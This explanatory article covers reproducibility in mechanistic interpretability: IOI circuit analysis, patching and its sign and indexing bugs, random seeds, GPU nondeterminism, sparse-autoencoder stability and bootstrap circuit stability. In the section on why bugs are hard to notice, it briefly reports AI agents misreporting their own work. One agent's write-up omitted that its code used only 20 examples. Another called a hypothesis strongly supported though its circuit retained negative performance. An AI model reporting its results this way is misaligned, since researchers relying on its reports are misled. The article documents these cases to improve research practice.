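# Reproducibility in mechanistic interpretability: seeds, data splits, tests of metric code, and code review

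## What a circuit analysis computes and where errors enter

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Engineers design the training, but the resulting procedure exists only in the network's weights, which number in the millions or billions for a language model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test those hypotheses. The test results are numbers computed by research code, so reproducibility is largely a matter of whether someone who repeats the work gets the same numbers and whether the code measured what it was meant to measure.

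Much mechanistic interpretability research takes the form of circuit analysis. A transformer language model consists of layers, each with several attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Every component reads from a running total, the residual stream, and adds its output to it, so a later component can use the output of any earlier one. The model can therefore be represented as a graph in which the nodes are components and the edges are the connections through which one component reads another's output. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour.

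### The standard example

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it predicts "Mary". The task of picking the name that is not the giver is called indirect object identification, or IOI. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) made IOI the field's standard example. It generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

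The main measure of the model's performance was the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before converting the scores to probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and a difference of *d* makes Mary *e^d* times as probable as John. Over 100,000 sentences, the mean difference was 3.56, which corresponds to a probability ratio of about 35, and the right name outscored the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because much of the remaining probability went to words other than the two names.

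Wang and colleagues traced the circuit by hand, working backwards from the output and looking at each stage for the heads that fed those already found. They ended with 26 of the model's 144 heads. In their account, some heads detect that John has appeared twice, others use that signal to turn the attention of the name mover heads away from John, and the name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit also includes backup heads that take over when the name movers fail, and negative heads that make the right answer less likely.

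The model is tiny by current standards, and automated search has replaced much of the hand tracing, but researchers still use the task. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library with thirteen algorithms for finding circuits. The library's developers have so far validated seven of them only on GPT-2 and IOI.

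### From prompts to a score

An analysis starts from matched pairs of prompts. The clean prompt elicits the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt resembles it but lacks or changes the relevant information. Wang and colleagues corrupted their sentences by replacing the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name repeats and no single answer is right. Other corruptions can identify different components, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several for the same task. Exchanging the roles of John and Mary, for instance, identifies the components that track who receives the drink, but not those that only register that a name has occurred twice.

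The first errors enter when a program draws the names and templates at random. If the researchers don't record the seed, the number that initialises the random generator, nobody can recover the exact prompts. If they score the circuit on the prompts they used to find it, instead of on a separate evaluation set, the score may make the circuit look better than it is. This is one form of leakage, which occurs whenever information from the evaluation set influences the circuit, its settings or the reference values used to compute its score.

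Next the code runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations, the vectors of numbers that each component outputs at each position. Most mistakes at this stage concern indexing, and some, like the following two, don't stop the program. The templates differ in length, so code that pads the short prompts on the right and then reads the last column gets the prediction after a padding symbol instead of after "to". GPT-2 also treats "Mary" with a leading space and "Mary" without one as different tokens, and only the version with the space continues the sentence naturally, so code that looks up the other version measures the wrong token.

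Activation patching uses the stored activations to test what each part of the model contributes. The code runs the model on one prompt, replaces a chosen activation with its value from the other prompt, and measures how the output changes. This requires a clean run, a corrupted run and a patched run. To test a single edge, the code changes only what one component receives from another. If the corrupted value on an edge cuts the logit difference from 3.5 to 1.5, the edge carried something the model used to favor "Mary".

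Researchers can patch corrupted values into a clean run or clean values into a corrupted run, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric. Suppose a late head needs signals from two earlier heads at once, and the earlier heads are patched one at a time. Patching corrupted values into a clean run finds both heads, because corrupting either signal breaks the behaviour. Patching clean values into a corrupted run finds neither, because restoring one signal does not bring the behaviour back. If either signal alone were enough, the results would be reversed. Code that confuses the source run with the destination run therefore still returns a table of effects, but they measure something other than what was intended.

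Patching every edge is slow. Pythia-160m, a model that also has 12 layers of 12 heads, has 11,467 edges in the graph that Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, search, and each edge needs its own run. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate from gradients, which measure how steeply the output responds to a small change in an activation. For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, Seth and colleagues give the score of the basic method, edge attribution patching (EAP), as

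$$s(u \to v) = (x_u - x'_u)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}$$

where $x_u$ is the activation of *u* on the clean prompt, $x'_u$ its activation on the corrupted prompt, $x_v$ the input to *v*, and $L$ the metric, here the logit difference. The first factor is how much the signal changes between the prompts, and the second is how strongly the metric reacts to what *v* reads. Their product estimates how far the logit difference would fall if one patched the edge. The estimate assumes that the metric responds in a straight line, which it often does not, and a variant called EAP-IG reduces the error by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean activation.

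The formula is short, and it is easy to get its sign wrong. Subtract the activations in the opposite order, or compute John minus Mary, or pass in a loss that falls as the model improves where the code expects a metric that rises, and every score changes sign. The top of the ranking then holds the edges that work against the right answer. (Make two of these mistakes together and they cancel, which is some comfort but not a method.)

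The analyst then keeps the highest-scoring edges and must judge how many to keep. Using scores on the evaluation set to decide this is leakage, even though the two sets of prompts share no sentence. The analyst must also choose whether to rank edges by signed score, which discards the edges of the negative heads, or by absolute size, which retains them. Specialists disagree about the best way to select edges. Seth and colleagues recommend EAP-IG as the default. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that on a copying task, in models larger than Pythia-160m, EAP-IG circuits kept 2 to 15% of the full model's accuracy. Circuits of the same size from ACDC, a slower method that removes edges one at a time and checks the output after each removal, kept 79 to 99%. They point out that ranking edges independently can leave a set of edges that do not connect.

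The next step is to ablate everything outside the circuit, which means removing each component's information by setting its activation to zero, to an average, or to its value on another prompt. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, probably because later components rely on the usual average, so they used averages over the corrupted sentences. They averaged within each template because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a name in another. Code can introduce errors at this step by averaging across templates, which mixes verbs with names; by taking averages from the evaluation prompts, which leaks evaluation data into the ablation; or by inverting the list of edges, which removes the circuit and keeps the rest.

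The last step is to report faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that survives ablation. In the 2022 study, the mean logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10 under ablation, so the circuit kept 87%. The score depends on the ablation method. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) obtained scores above 100% and below 0% for the same circuit by changing how they ablated. Even accuracy, the simplest metric, needs a definition. The 2022 study reports 99.3% accuracy for GPT-2 small on IOI, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% and calls that normal. A stricter test, in which Mary must score higher than every other token in the vocabulary rather than just John, could explain the gap, as could a different set of prompts.

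### Reproduction, replication and stability

Scientific fields use "reproducibility" and "replicability" in different and sometimes contradictory ways, as the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) observes. Its definitions are a good starting point. Reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and replicability means getting consistent results across studies that ask the same question, each with its own data. In circuit analysis, a generator produces the data and can make new prompts with almost no effort, so it makes sense to count a new implementation as replication too.

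A second person reproduces the IOI result if she runs the IOI repository on the original prompts and gets 87% again. She replicates the finding if she writes her own prompt generator and patching code from the published description and also finds that a few late heads copy the right name to the output. The result is stable if the circuit and its score stay about the same when she moves the cutoff slightly or draws another few hundred sentences.

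A study can pass the first of these tests and fail the second. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to check interpretability studies. One of these, produced by another AI agent, examined how a model predicts several tokens in a row to complete an acronym. The study reported a score of 0.66, but the checking agent got 0.72 when it followed the written instructions. The original code looped over only the first 20 examples, which the write-up did not mention. Rerunning that code would presumably give 0.66 every time, but a faithful implementation of the description gives a different score. The discrepancy did little harm here, since the two circuits overlapped and the second score was better. Bai and colleagues classify the case under reproducibility, which shows that the terminology is still unsettled.

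The 2022 result is not stable. Rerunning its evaluation as written should return about 87%, but the median score rose well above 100% when Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of whole components, at the token positions that the circuit specifies. Researchers also have to say what is supposed to be stable, because a finding about function may hold even when the list of edges changes. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their searches on fresh samples, they found circuits with different edges that performed the same computation.

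### Why a bug is hard to notice

Programmers usually check a program's output against a known answer, such as a correctly sorted list. Circuit analysis normally has no known answer to check against, because people use it to find circuits they do not already know. Bayat Makou and colleagues had no reference circuit for their copying task, so they could set their cutoff only by the circuit's size and faithfulness, which the code being checked also computes.

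Even when researchers know a model's algorithm exactly, which circuit is correct can depend on the ablation, so artificial models help less than one would hope. Researchers make these models by compiling a simple program into the weights of a tiny transformer. Miller and colleagues examined one that reports what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. The model uses only the position information carried by one of its edges, and this information is the same for every input. Setting the edge to zero removes that information, so the edge belongs in the circuit under this ablation. Replacing the edge's value with its value from another input preserves the information and leaves the output unchanged, so under this ablation the edge does not belong. If the reference circuit assumes one ablation and the search uses the other, the mismatch looks exactly like a fault in the search algorithm.

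Wrong scores also tend to look respectable. Wang and colleagues built a deliberately naive version of their circuit, without the backup and negative heads, and its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's, against a gap of 0.46 for the real one. A bug that silently dropped those heads would have improved the result. What exposed the naive circuit was a further test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared what was left: the model coped far better than the circuit did. (The fuller circuit failed the hardest version of this test as well, with a gap of up to 3.09.)

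A small effect is just as ambiguous. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because the backup heads took over. A patching function that fails to change anything also produces a small drop. Large effects can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that, on a corrupted prompt that favours John, a patch that merely damages the model lowers John's score and so raises the logit difference, as if it had restored the right answer.

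IOI is the exception that has a published answer, but that answer is now so well known that GPT-5 can describe the circuit fluently when asked. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces one such description, which credits the discovery to Anthropic, although the researchers worked at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. An AI agent replicating the finding can therefore reach the expected conclusion from memory, whatever its code returns. Bai and colleagues report a possible case. The agent's circuit retained −4.2% of the model's logit difference, so on average it slightly preferred the wrong name, yet the write-up described the hypothesis as strongly supported.

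## Random seeds and what they do not fix

Random choices in an IOI analysis begin when a program fills in the sentence templates and continue at almost every later step. A pseudo-random generator turns a seed into a long sequence of numbers that look random, and a typical study uses several generators. Python, NumPy (a numerical library) and PyTorch (the library that runs most research models) each have their own, and seeding one does not affect the others.

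| Random draw | Generator that usually controls it |
|---|---|
| Names, places and templates in the clean prompts | Python or NumPy |
| Replacement names, and the pairing of corrupted with clean prompts | Python or NumPy |
| Noise added to embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens | PyTorch, on the CPU or the GPU |
| Starting values of a learned mask or a sparse autoencoder | PyTorch's global generator |
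| Order of the training data | The data loader's PyTorch generator |
| Random circuits that serve as a baseline | Python or NumPy |
| Training of the studied model | The generators of whoever trained it |

A learned mask gives every component an adjustable weight, and an optimiser tunes the weights until a small set of components preserves the behaviour. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as sums of a few directions. Both start from random values, and different starts can lead to different results. Seth and colleagues compare each circuit with random circuits of the same size, so whether a circuit is judged to beat chance also depends partly on which random circuits are drawn.

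No seed in the analysis script affects the last row. The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found belong to one trained model, and a second training run of the same design might have produced a different circuit.

### One seed for each draw

Many scripts set a single global seed at the top. This works until someone adds a random draw, which shifts every later draw by one. For example, after `random.seed(0)`, Python's first three draws are 0.844, 0.758 and 0.421. Suppose the script uses the first to choose a template and the second to choose a name. If a colleague adds a line near the top that prints a random template as a check, that line uses 0.844, so the script chooses the real template with 0.758 and the name with 0.421. The prompts change even though the log still records seed 0.

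Separate generators confine the damage:

```python
import json, random
import numpy as np
import torch
from torch.utils.data import DataLoader

seeds = {"prompts": 101, "corruption": 102, "noise": 103,
         "order": 104, "baseline": 105, "init": 106}
with open("seeds.json", "w") as f:
    json.dump(seeds, f)

prompt_rng   = random.Random(seeds["prompts"])
corrupt_rng  = random.Random(seeds["corruption"])
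baseline_rng = np.random.default_rng(seeds["baseline"])
noise_gen    = torch.Generator().manual_seed(seeds["noise"])
order_gen    = torch.Generator().manual_seed(seeds["order"])

pairs  = make_pairs(prompt_rng, corrupt_rng)
noise  = torch.randn(noise_shape, generator=noise_gen)
loader = DataLoader(pairs, shuffle=True, generator=order_gen)
random_circuit = baseline_rng.choice(n_edges, size=200, replace=False)

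with torch.random.fork_rng():        # restores the global generator afterwards
    torch.manual_seed(seeds["init"])
    mask = LearnedMask(n_edges)
```

The last block handles code that does not accept a generator, as is the case for most PyTorch layers. It sets the global seed, builds the mask and then restores the global generator's previous state. The seeds all differ because two generators of the same kind with the same seed produce the same numbers, so reusing a seed would correlate draws that should be independent.

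Even with the same seed, adding a draw to `make_pairs` changes all the later prompts from that random stream, so it's safer to save the prompts themselves along with the seed. Data loaders that use several worker processes need extra care, and PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) includes a short function that seeds Python and NumPy inside each worker.

### Arithmetic that a seed does not control

A seed fixes the random draws but not the arithmetic. According to PyTorch, results may differ between releases, between platforms, and between CPU and GPU, even with identical seeds. The underlying cause is that computers round most numbers to a fixed number of significant digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He and colleagues, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then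 subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to change the first sum. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

Horace He and colleagues argue that results vary in the forward pass, the computation from prompt to output, because of changes in batch size, the number of prompts that the model processes together. GPU code splits the work differently for small and large batches, which changes the order of addition. A common explanation is that a GPU divides long sums among many cores, which finish in an unpredictable order. He and colleagues argue that this is wrong for the forward pass. They multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time.

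On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines requested 1,000 completions of one prompt from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the GPU code to add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new code was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 55, or 42 with a better attention routine.

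Circuit researchers mostly choose their own batches, so server load rarely affects their results. But someone who repeats the IOI analysis on a smaller GPU and halves the batch size to fit its memory will get slightly different activations. The differences usually stay small because the IOI metric uses only one prediction per prompt, so a changed word can't affect later ones.

Attribution patching has a further source of variation because it needs a backward pass to compute gradients. PyTorch lists three fast attention routines that are deterministic in the forward pass but, by default, not in the backward pass. Activation patching may therefore give identical results across runs on one machine with one seed, while edge attribution patching (EAP) scores vary. This does not affect studies whose tools let researchers read or patch the attention pattern, because the fast routines never store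 that pattern and such tools have to compute attention the slower way.

`torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` makes PyTorch use deterministic versions of operations where they exist and raise an error for operations known to have none. With `warn_only=True`, the fast attention routines print a warning that is easy to miss in a long log, then run as before. Scripts often also set `cudnn.benchmark = False`, but this setting is for convolutions, which GPT-2 doesn't use.

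Numerical precision has a larger effect. Single precision keeps about seven significant decimal digits, and bfloat16, a compact format common for large models, keeps between two and three. Near 15, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0625 apart. If the logits for "Mary" and "John" are both about that size, their difference can change only in steps of 0.0625, and a patch whose true effect is 0.02 may appear to do nothing. In single precision, the steps are about one millionth. A log of seeds is therefore incomplete without the GPU model, library versions, batch size and precision.

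### A near-tie at the cutoff

An error in the seventh digit can change which edges a circuit includes, because discovery ends with a yes-or-no decision about every edge. The same error hardly affects a mean logit difference of 3.10. Suppose an analyst keeps the 200 highest-scoring edges, and edges A and B compete for the last place. Each score is the sum of contributions from three batches of prompts, and the computer keeps seven significant digits.

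| Edge | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Exact sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.00000 | 1.000004 | −20.00000 | 1.000004 |
| B | 0.5000010 | 0.3000010 | 0.2000010 | 1.000003 |

A's score exceeds B's by one part in a million. If the computer adds A's first and third contributions and then the second, it gets 1.000004, and A joins the circuit. If it adds them from left to right, the first step gives 21.000004, which rounds to 21.00000, and subtracting 20 leaves 1.000000. B's contributions are small enough that they sum to 1.000003 in any order, so B joins the circuit instead. The two runs use the same seed, prompts and model but produce different circuits. In bfloat16, both scores would round to exactly 1, and the choice would depend on how the sorting routine handles ties.

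The two circuits share 199 of the 201 edges that appear in either, a Jaccard index of 0.99. Attribution patching scores edges independently, so the difference does not spread to other edges. ACDC is more sensitive to such changes, because one changed decision alters the graph on which it makes all the later ones. Analysts can check for the problem by rerunning the scoring at a different batch size. If the scores move by more than the gap between the last edge kept and the first edge dropped, the choice between those edges is arbitrary.

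### Three levels of claim

Researchers who call a result reproducible may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own test.

In the narrowest sense, a result is reproducible if the code gives identical output on one machine. Researchers can test this by running the script twice from a fresh start and comparing the saved scores bit for bit. A mismatch means that some random draw has no seed or some operation is non-deterministic. The test is useful even when the last digit doesn't matter, because an unseeded draw can change the scores by much more than that.

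Bit-for-bit agreement across machines is an unrealistic standard, so researchers should state a tolerance before they compare results. For the IOI circuit, they might require the mean logit difference to agree within 0.01 and no more than two of the 200 edges to change when a colleague reruns the code on a different GPU with a different batch size. The tolerance has to be small relative to the effect being studied. The circuit and the full model differ by 0.46 in logit difference, so a tolerance of 0.01 is small enough for that comparison, but 0.3 would be too large.

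Readers usually care most about whether the conclusion would be the same with other seeds. To test this, researchers state the conclusion precisely enough for a program to check, such as "at least two of the ten highest-scoring heads copy the remaining name to the output". They then repeat the whole analysis with new seeds and report how often the statement holds. It helps to change one seed at a time first, since that shows which random draw the result depends on.

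A result from a single fixed seed supports a claim about that seed only. Running seed 42 a hundred times repeats one observation and gives no information about what seed 43 would have produced. Reporting only one seed also allows researchers to try several and keep the one that worked best, perhaps without thinking of this as a choice.

If a conclusion fails for a fraction $p$ of seeds, then $n$ independent runs all support it with probability $(1-p)^n$. With three runs, this probability stays above 5% until $p$ reaches 63%, so three agreeing runs can't rule out a lower failure rate at the 95% level. Ten agreeing runs bring the limit down to 26%. Seth and colleagues measured stability with three resamples of the data, under seeds 42 to 44, and ran their other experiments with one seed, which they list as a limitation. Their practice is fairly typical of the field, partly because each new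 seed requires another full analysis.

### Models trained with different seeds

Changing the studied model's training seed is the test that takes the most compute, and few developers release versions of a model trained with different seeds. The Pythia family is an exception. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) examined 36 Pythia models, nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 points during training.

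He looked for a very simple component, the 1-back head, which directs its attention to the token just before the current one. For each head $h$ and each sentence of $n$ tokens, he computed

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$$

where $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the share of attention that token $i$ gives to its predecessor. A head that always looks one token back scores 1. The sentences came from ten English stories of about a thousand words each.

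In all four model sizes, strong 1-back attention consistently appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. The curves of the highest score over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. These correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two curves that start low, rise at about the same time and level off will correlate strongly. Only four of the 16 checkpoints came after step 1,000, so small differences in timing could also easily go unnoticed. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more sharply, and their scores peaked higher.

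The location varied much more. In the smallest model, the heads formed in layer 3 under some seeds and in layer 4 under others. Locations matched poorly across model sizes, though the heads showed some tendency to form in the middle layers. As Trott points out, a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, since nothing in training favours head 1 over head 5 for a particular function.

A replication of the IOI circuit in a new model should therefore test whether some heads perform the same functions and pass information to one another in the same order. Failure to find the same 26 head numbers would prove nothing. Even for 1-back heads, which attend to the previous token, it is an open question whether they perform the same function in different models. Trott measured where these heads attend but did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions, and the IOI circuit is far more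 complicated than a 1-back head.

### Autoencoders trained with different seeds

Some researchers build circuits from sparse autoencoder features instead of attention heads. The autoencoder approximates an activation vector $h$ as $W_{\text{dec}}z + b$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, or feature, that researchers try to describe in words. If these features were the model's real units of computation, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones.

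Sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds often learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed for the starting weights. They matched features across each pair to maximize total similarity and counted a match as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). On Pythia-160m, 42% of features were shared. On Llama 3 8B, with a larger autoencoder, 30% were. Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of one autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the other eight.

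One of the unmatched features responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that another run would find the same feature.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a close match. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. With more training, the unstable share fell, then levelled off near 8% at ten billion tokens.

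These results look better than the earlier ones partly because the test is easier. Paulo and Belrose required both the direction that detects a feature and the direction that writes it to match, while Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the direction that writes it. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts opposite directions as similar and leaves out features that collapsed during training. Because the matching rules differ, a percentage of shared features means little unless the rule is reported with it.

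Feature stability also depends on the type of autoencoder. Gerasimov and colleagues used one that keeps only the 64 strongest features for each token. An older type, which penalises the total activation instead, had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones at a similar sparsity. However, it explained less of the variance in the activations (83%, compared with 89% for the newer type).

Removing stable features also did far more harm to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one to make up for unstable features being active less often. Together, the unstable features of different runs occupied much the same region of the activation space. For comparison, two arrows are enough to describe any position on a flat surface, but many pairs of arrows will do, so two runs can arrive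 at different pairs while describing the same surface. The researchers built artificial data with 80 unconstrained features and 20 confined to a plane. The unconstrained features reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane did so only about a quarter of the time. The researchers note that this demonstrates one possible mechanism and does not prove that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

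Perhaps the best argument for checking several seeds is a control experiment with autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score well, but the features that were stable across seeds mostly disappeared.

Reusing one seed can also exaggerate the agreement between autoencoders. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Another group had used that collection to match features between neighbouring layers and reported good results. Paulo and Belrose think those results probably depend on the shared seed, since autoencoders that start from the same values are more likely to end up alike.

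A conclusion may still hold when the individual features change. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks trained to solve differential equations, and the features of its autoencoders matched poorly across seeds, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.35. Its measure of how concentrated the causal effects are was stable across training seeds of the studied networks, which is encouraging about the networks. A direct test of whether the measure is also stable across autoencoder seeds would instead hold the network fixed and recompute the measure with each autoencoder.

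## How much circuits change when the data are resampled

Even with every seed fixed, a researcher has only the prompts those seeds produced. A circuit found on 300 sentences about Mary and John is meant to explain indirect object identification in general, so it is an estimate from a sample. Another 300 sentences would give a somewhat different estimate. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat circuit discovery this way in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* and measure how much the estimates vary.

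### From per-prompt scores to a measure of stability

Let $S_i(e)$ be the patching score of edge $e$ on prompt $i$. The analyst wants the average of this score over every prompt the task could contain, and estimates it from the $N$ prompts at hand:

$$\hat\mu(e) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i(e)$$

The edges with the largest absolute averages become the circuit.

An edge's effect varies a good deal between prompts. Méloux and colleagues patched every edge of GPT-2 small on individual prompts, for IOI and for a task called Greater-Than, in which the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean) was often close to 0.5 for the exact effects. It often exceeded 1 for the fast estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP), so the approximation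 adds noise.

Averaging removes much of this noise. With a coefficient of variation of 1 and 100 prompts, the average has a standard error of about 10%, which is too small to remove an edge that scores five times the cutoff. But two edges near the cutoff whose true scores differ by 2% would be ranked in the wrong order about 44% of the time, if their errors are independent. The circuit's stability therefore depends largely on how many edges score close to the cutoff.

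The bootstrap measures this without new data. It draws $N$ prompts with replacement from the original $N$, finds a circuit, and repeats. For methods that average per-prompt scores, the analyst can store the scores once and resample the stored rows:

```python
from itertools import combinations

# scores: one row per prompt, one column per edge
rng = np.random.default_rng(107)
n = len(scores)
circuits = []
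for _ in range(100):
    rows = rng.integers(0, n, size=n)       # with replacement
    mean = scores[rows].mean(axis=0)
    circuits.append(set(np.argsort(-np.abs(mean))[:200]))

overlap = np.mean([len(a & b) / len(a | b)
                   for a, b in combinations(circuits, 2)])
```

The stored scores for 500 prompts and GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges take about 65 megabytes in single precision. ACDC makes its decisions in sequence, so it has to run again on every resampled dataset.

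The last line computes the mean pairwise Jaccard index over all 4,950 pairs of circuits. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting it with the coefficient of variation of the circuit error. The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's. The coefficient of variation is misleading without the mean error. In their results, circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.2-1B had a coefficient of 0.04, while one set of IOI circuits in GPT-2 small had a coefficient of 0.40. The agreement circuits look ten times steadier by this measure, but their mean error was 0.80, compared with 0.01 for the IOI circuits.

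### One hundred bootstrap datasets

Méloux and colleagues generated 100 bootstrap datasets and used EAP-IG to rerun the whole discovery procedure on each. They tested IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They also found circuits on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. Circuits from different bootstrap datasets had an average Jaccard index of 0.561, compared with 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases.

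| Task and model | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, new data | Overlap, paraphrase | Error, bootstrap | Error, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
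| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The researchers did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, so the averages cover different cases. Over the five rows that have all three overlaps, the means are 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new data and 0.80 for paraphrases. The perfect score for agreement in GPT-2 small is not very informative, because that circuit has only one edge.

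Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap datasets. They stress that the field would have to agree on a principled threshold. Only one of the eight cases in the table, the one-edge circuit, meets this criterion.

A fixed threshold is also much stricter for small circuits. If two circuits of $k$ edges differ by one swapped edge, their Jaccard index is $(k-1)/(k+1)$, so a circuit of nine edges or fewer fails after any swap, while a 200-edge circuit still passes with 22 edges swapped. Several of the Llama circuits for IOI have fewer than ten edges.

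Many of the unstable circuits were also poor explanations. Llama's bootstrap circuits for IOI disagreed with the full model on about two prompts in three. Their instability is a good reason to distrust them, but it is weak evidence about circuits that do reproduce the behaviour. The IOI circuits in GPT-2 small are a fairer test. Their error was 0.11 and their overlap was 0.67, which means that two circuits of equal size share about 80% of their edges.

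### Repeated prompts and the gap between the arms

Oddly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than generating new prompts did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is robust to changes in the prompts. The repeats in a bootstrap dataset might seem to be another explanation, since 1,000 prompts drawn with replacement from 1,000 include only about 632 distinct ones.

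For a method that averages scores, however, repeated prompts should not lower the overlap. Suppose an edge's score has variance $\sigma^2$ across prompts. Its average over a fresh dataset of $N$ prompts has variance $\sigma^2/N$, so the difference between the averages from two fresh datasets has variance $2\sigma^2/N$. The difference between two bootstrap averages has about the same variance, because each varies around the original dataset's average with a variance of about $\sigma^2/N$. The repeats do make each bootstrap average a worse estimate of the true mean, about as uncertain as an average over $N/2$ fresh prompts.

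Circuits from bootstrap datasets should, if anything, agree more than circuits from fresh datasets, because they all share the sampling noise of one original dataset. If all edges mattered equally and only noise separated their scores, the scores from two fresh datasets would be uncorrelated across edges, but those from two bootstrap datasets would have a correlation of about 0.5. High bootstrap stability can therefore partly reflect the shared sample.

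The gap probably has another cause, such as a difference in the original datasets, their sizes or the number of edges kept. The errors also suggest this. Llama's error on IOI was 0.66 in the bootstrap arm and 0.15 with new data, and halving the effective number of prompts is unlikely to have so large an effect. In GPT-2 small, new data lowered the IOI error from 0.11 to 0.03, yet the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the model's, was about 38 times as high. A cleaner comparison would draw bootstrap and fresh datasets of the same size from one large pool and score every circuit on the same held-out prompts. The figure of 0.561 describes how much these circuits vary under the bootstrap, but without that comparison, the contrast with 0.79 does not show that new prompts change circuits less than resampled ones do.

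### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues also compared seven configurations of the discovery method on fixed data. The configurations differed in how they estimated scores, combined them across prompts and ablated edges. They measured each circuit's overlap with the median circuit of the seven. For Greater-Than in Llama Instruct, the lowest overlap was 0.086. The median circuit had 28 edges and the other circuit had 10, so they shared only three.

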